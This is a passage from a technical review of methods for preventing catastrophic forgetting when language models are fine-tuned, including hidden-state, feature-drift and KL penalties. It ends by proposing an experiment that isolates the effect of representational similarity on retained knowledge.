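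Penalizing hidden-state changes provides better causal evidence, because researchers can train the same model on the same data with and without the penalty. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied such a penalty to a small part of the model. A function vector represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find a task's function vector, they gave the model worked examples of the task and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. They then ran the model on examples with shuffled answers and inserted these averages one head at a time. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the ten heads where this most increased the probability of the right answer.

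During fine-tuning, they added two penalties to the usual loss:

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{LM}}+\alpha_1\sum_{(l,k)\in\mathcal S}\lVert h_{lk}^{\text{old}}(x)-h_{lk}(x)\rVert^2+\alpha_2\,\ell_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of ten heads, and $h_{lk}$ is the output of head $k$ in layer $l$. The first penalty discourages changes in those outputs on the new task's inputs. The second keeps the model's output probabilities close to those the earlier model produces when the new task's function vector is added at layer 9.

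In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on five classification tasks in turn. When tests of general ability included worked examples in the prompt, the average score fell from 54.4 to 27.7 after ordinary LoRA training, but only to 53.2 with the penalties. Accuracy on the new tasks was also slightly higher with the penalties, at 85.5% compared with 83.8%. Results were less consistent in other experiments. For Mistral-7B trained on a mixed sequence of tasks, the penalties lowered the average score on general tests without worked examples by 2.4 points.

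Jiang and colleagues also intervened on models that had already forgotten. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, adding the test's original function vector to the hidden state raised scores by an average of 7.3 points in one set of models. In another case, subtracting the vector for the newly learned task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. They tried five layers and reported the best result, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would with a layer chosen in advance. Still, changing a specific representation recovered lost answers, which is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation across runs.

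On the three tests where models forgot, performance generally followed the similarity of function vectors across 40 measurements per test. It followed overall similarity, measured by the cosine similarity of last-layer hidden states or the distance between weights, much less closely. The training method combined a hidden-state penalty with a KL penalty, so its gains don't show how much each contributed.

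Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, penalised drift in the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature $i$, they measured the average change $d_i$ in its activation and used the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\beta}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}p_i\max(0,d_i-\varepsilon_s)^2+\frac{\alpha}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\max(0,\varepsilon_p m_i-d_i)^2$$

where $F$ is the number of features. The middle term penalises a protected feature ($p_i$ near 1) only if it drifts by more than $\varepsilon_s$. The last term requires features that the new task uses ($m_i$ near 1) to change by at least $\varepsilon_p$.

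The researchers trained Gemma-2 9B-it on eight tasks in turn, including Chinese stance detection, code completion and arithmetic. One version of the method stored no old data and measured drift from the base model. Another stored hidden states from 200 examples of each earlier task and limited how much those states could change. In the table, retention is the average share of each task's initial score that the model kept at the end of the sequence. The learning score is the average performance on each task just after training on it.

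| Method | Retention | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 69.3% | 0.564 |
| EWC | 89.6% | 0.584 |
| EWC, 100 times as strong | 99.1% | 0.412 |
| Replaying 10% of old examples | 93.2% | 0.576 |
| Feature penalty, no old data | 93.2% | 0.580 |
| Feature penalty, stored hidden states | 97.0% | 0.570 |

The strongest version of EWC retained almost everything because it learned much less. The feature penalties improved retention without such a large drop in learning. With stored hidden states, retention also rose from 74.5% to 92.6% on a sequence of ten biomedical tasks, while the learning score hardly changed. These results are good evidence that the penalty itself reduced forgetting, but they measure retention of the tasks in the sequence, not how much of the base model's original knowledge survived.

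However, keeping the model as close as possible to its base did not give the best results. In a single-seed comparison, Ning and colleagues kept the protection term and added a term that requires some features to move. Retention rose from 84.5% to 90.8%, and learning improved slightly. Allowing protected features less drift made training unstable and lowered overall performance. The results seem to have depended more on which features moved than on how much the model changed overall.

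Work on image models shows the trade-off more directly. Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, trained SigLIP to find matching product photographs and tested whether it could still match pictures of food. A penalty on weight changes kept the model from losing its ability to match food only when the penalty was so strong that the model barely learned. A penalty on changes to the image vectors, measured on unrelated photographs, could keep performance on food almost constant, but stronger penalties made the model worse at matching products. Because the image vectors are the output used for search, this result is closer to evidence for preserving outputs than for preserving the middle layers of a language model.

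Methods that don't directly constrain hidden states often still keep them closer to the base model's than standard SFT does. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), the average cosine distance between hidden states before and after training reached about 11% with SFT but only about 5% with self-distillation, which constrains outputs. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) limits changes to the weights and also reports less hidden-state drift than standard SFT in most of its comparisons. Two other methods, SFT on oracle labels and averaging weights with the base model, also reduced forgetting without a hidden-state penalty. A penalty on any one of hidden states, weights or outputs will usually affect the other two, so we can't tell from its success which change protected the knowledge.

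A method may also preserve information without preserving behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested a pull towards the pretrained weights, which protected the model's representations of the deleted grammar rules but not its use of them.

### Preserving only what affects the output

Ning and colleagues' results raise the possibility that much of a layer's geometry doesn't need protection. In *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?*, Saadi and Wang (2026) argue this for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. In their view, a hidden representation matters only through its effect on the output, so the small model should copy only the coordinates that affect the output.

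To find these coordinates, they measure how sensitive a summary $f$ of the model's output is to each coordinate $h_i$ and average over many inputs:

$$G_i=\mathbb E_x\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial h_i}\right|$$

If a small change moves each coordinate by $\delta_i$, then the average change in output is at most about

$$\sum_i G_i\,|\delta_i|$$

ignoring terms of second order. Suppose one coordinate has a sensitivity of 0.001 and another has a sensitivity of 2. Moving the first by 10 changes the output by at most about 0.01, while moving the second by 0.1 could change it by 0.2. Raw distance would register the first change as 100 times as large. CKA has a similar problem because it gives weight to variance, whatever that variance does to the output.

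Saadi and Wang tested the idea by removing coordinates from a trained model. On three language-understanding tasks, performance hardly changed when they removed up to half of the coordinates, starting with the least important, but it dropped sharply when they removed even a modest share of the most important ones. Copying only important coordinates also worked slightly better than matching representations with CKA. When GPT-2 models learned to classify film reviews, the small model reached 95.09% accuracy with selective copying and 94.65% with CKA.

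The argument is convincing for a known task but harder to apply to everything a model knows. A coordinate that is useless for judging film reviews could be essential for recalling composers' home towns. Calculating $G_i$ over general text doesn't solve the problem, because a coordinate that matters only for facts about Ilse Varnholt would have almost no effect on most sentences. If one sentence in 100,000 mentions her and the coordinate has a sensitivity of 5 there and 0 elsewhere, its average sensitivity is 0.00005. A selective penalty would leave the coordinate unprotected. A penalty on all hidden states would protect it a little, but would also restrict many harmless changes.

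Current sensitivity is also a poor guide to knowledge that the model has stored but isn't using. If a developer calculated sensitivity only while Luo and colleagues' model was writing, the representations of the deleted rules might look unimportant, even though the model still needed them for reading.

### Separating the effects of preference training

Whether preference training preserves knowledge is difficult to answer because it usually comes with other choices that affect forgetting. The first is the starting model. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the forgetting caused by preference training as

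$$F=C(\pi_{\text{ref}})-C(\pi_\theta)$$

where $C$ is average performance on general benchmarks, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\pi_\theta$ is the preference-trained one. The reference is usually an SFT model. Suppose a pretrained model scores 70, falls to 64 after SFT, and then to 63 after DPO. Preference training cost one point, although comparing the final model with the pretrained one would suggest a loss of seven. A similarity score would mix the two stages in the same way.

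KL regularisation is another complication. As *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) explains, DPO comes from an objective that rewards preferred answers while penalising KL divergence from the reference. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the amount by which the log-probability of an answer $y$ is higher in the model being trained than in the reference. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, the loss is

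$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\,(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l))}\right)$$

The DPO loss includes the reference model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the trained model is constrained to stay close to it. If a DPO model does stay close to its reference, the cause may be this constraint rather than the human preferences.

In most of Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting. They attribute reinforcement learning's low forgetting mainly to on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model still caused considerable forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

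A simple simulation illustrates this explanation by representing old knowledge and a new task as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. Training on examples of the new task stretched the model towards the new peak and took probability away from the old one, reducing the model's overlap with the old peak by 0.12. Training on the model's own samples moved a part of the distribution that was already separate and left the old peak largely intact. This advantage depended on the model starting with two peaks. When it started with only one, training on its own samples lost slightly more of the old peak (0.70) than training on examples did (0.64).

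Chen and colleagues used automatic checks of correctness, so their results apply to reinforcement learning in general rather than to training on human preferences. When DPO uses a fixed set of answers, as it often does, it would not get the same benefit from on-policy data. The content of the preferences matters too. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models with DPO on one set of preferences after another. The results ranged from forgetting in both directions to improvement on the earlier preferences, depending on how the objectives were related and how strong the training signal was.

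Constraining internal layers during DPO hasn't settled whether keeping representations close to the base model preserves knowledge. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) keep DPO's usual KL constraint and let training rotate weight vectors and change their lengths, while preserving the angles between them. They argue that these angles encode knowledge and that the method keeps the model from moving too far from the reference model. But hidden states can change even when the angles between weights don't. For example, two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) output 10 and 1 for the input (10, 1). Rotating both weight vectors by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which are still at right angles, but the outputs become 1 and −10, and the cosine between the old and new outputs is 0. The method also trains very few parameters,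 which could reduce forgetting by itself.

A cleaner test of preference training would start every run from the same SFT model and use the same prompts, pairs of answers and KL constraint. Half the runs would use the real preference labels, and half would use random ones. Researchers would make this comparison both with fixed answers and with answers generated by the model during training. Since random labels might change the model less, researchers should also compare runs that have moved equally far from the SFT model. If retention still differed, that would be reasonable evidence that the preferences themselves affect it.

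### An experiment that varies similarity alone

To test whether closeness itself preserves knowledge, a researcher needs models that differ in representational similarity but match in how well they learned the new task, how far their weights moved and how much their outputs changed. One way is to fine-tune many copies of a base model on legal contracts with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1(D-d)^2+\lambda_2\big(\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert-r\big)^2+\lambda_3(\mathrm{KL}-\kappa)^2$$

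Here $D$ is the average distance between the copy's hidden states and the base model's on general text, divided by the length of the base model's hidden states. The researcher chooses the layers before training and randomly assigns each copy a target $d$, such as 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. All copies have the same target $r$ for the distance between their weights $\theta$ and the base model's weights $\theta_0$, and the same target $\kappa$ for KL divergence. Training stops when each copy reaches the same accuracy on questions about contracts. All copies should use the same learning rate, with several random seeds for each value of $d$.

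The researcher would need pilot runs to find values of $r$ and $\kappa$ that copies can reach at all three levels of drift. In the main experiment, the researcher should keep copies that miss their targets, because those that succeed may be unusual in other ways. They should compare the groups as assigned and report how well the groups matched.

The first version of the experiment should match KL only on the contract questions. Matching it on questions about old facts would force the copies to give similar answers to those questions, and those answers are the outcome under study. A second version could also match KL on general text, to test whether hidden states affect retention beyond any effect on ordinary outputs.

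The researcher would test the fine-tuned model on several thousand facts, such as Ilse Varnholt's home town, that the base model knew and that appear in neither the fine-tuning data nor the data used to compute the penalties. The number of lost answers would measure behavioural forgetting. To find out whether those answers were still recoverable, the researcher would train new probes and also retrain the model on some of the facts before testing it on the others.

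A separate comparison should test whether the direction of drift matters. Half of the copies with the highest drift target could have an extra penalty that steers changes towards coordinates with little effect on the output, using Saadi and Wang's measure on a broad set of inputs. If those copies retained as much knowledge as the low-drift copies while the other half forgot more, that would support protecting only the geometry that affects the output. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to expect direction to matter. It found that changing the strength of a KL penalty mostly traded new learning against general ability, but that training separated layers gave more accuracy per unit of drift than training adjacent layers with the same tuning budget.

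Rescaling the inner units of a finished copy's MLPs would be a useful check, because it lowers CKA on those units without changing any answer except through rounding. If measured retention changed noticeably, something would be wrong with the test. If retention among the trained copies fell steadily as the drift target rose, that would be evidence that closeness helps preserve knowledge. If retention were about the same at all three targets, a developer would have little reason to penalise hidden-state drift in similar training runs and could concentrate on the outputs instead.
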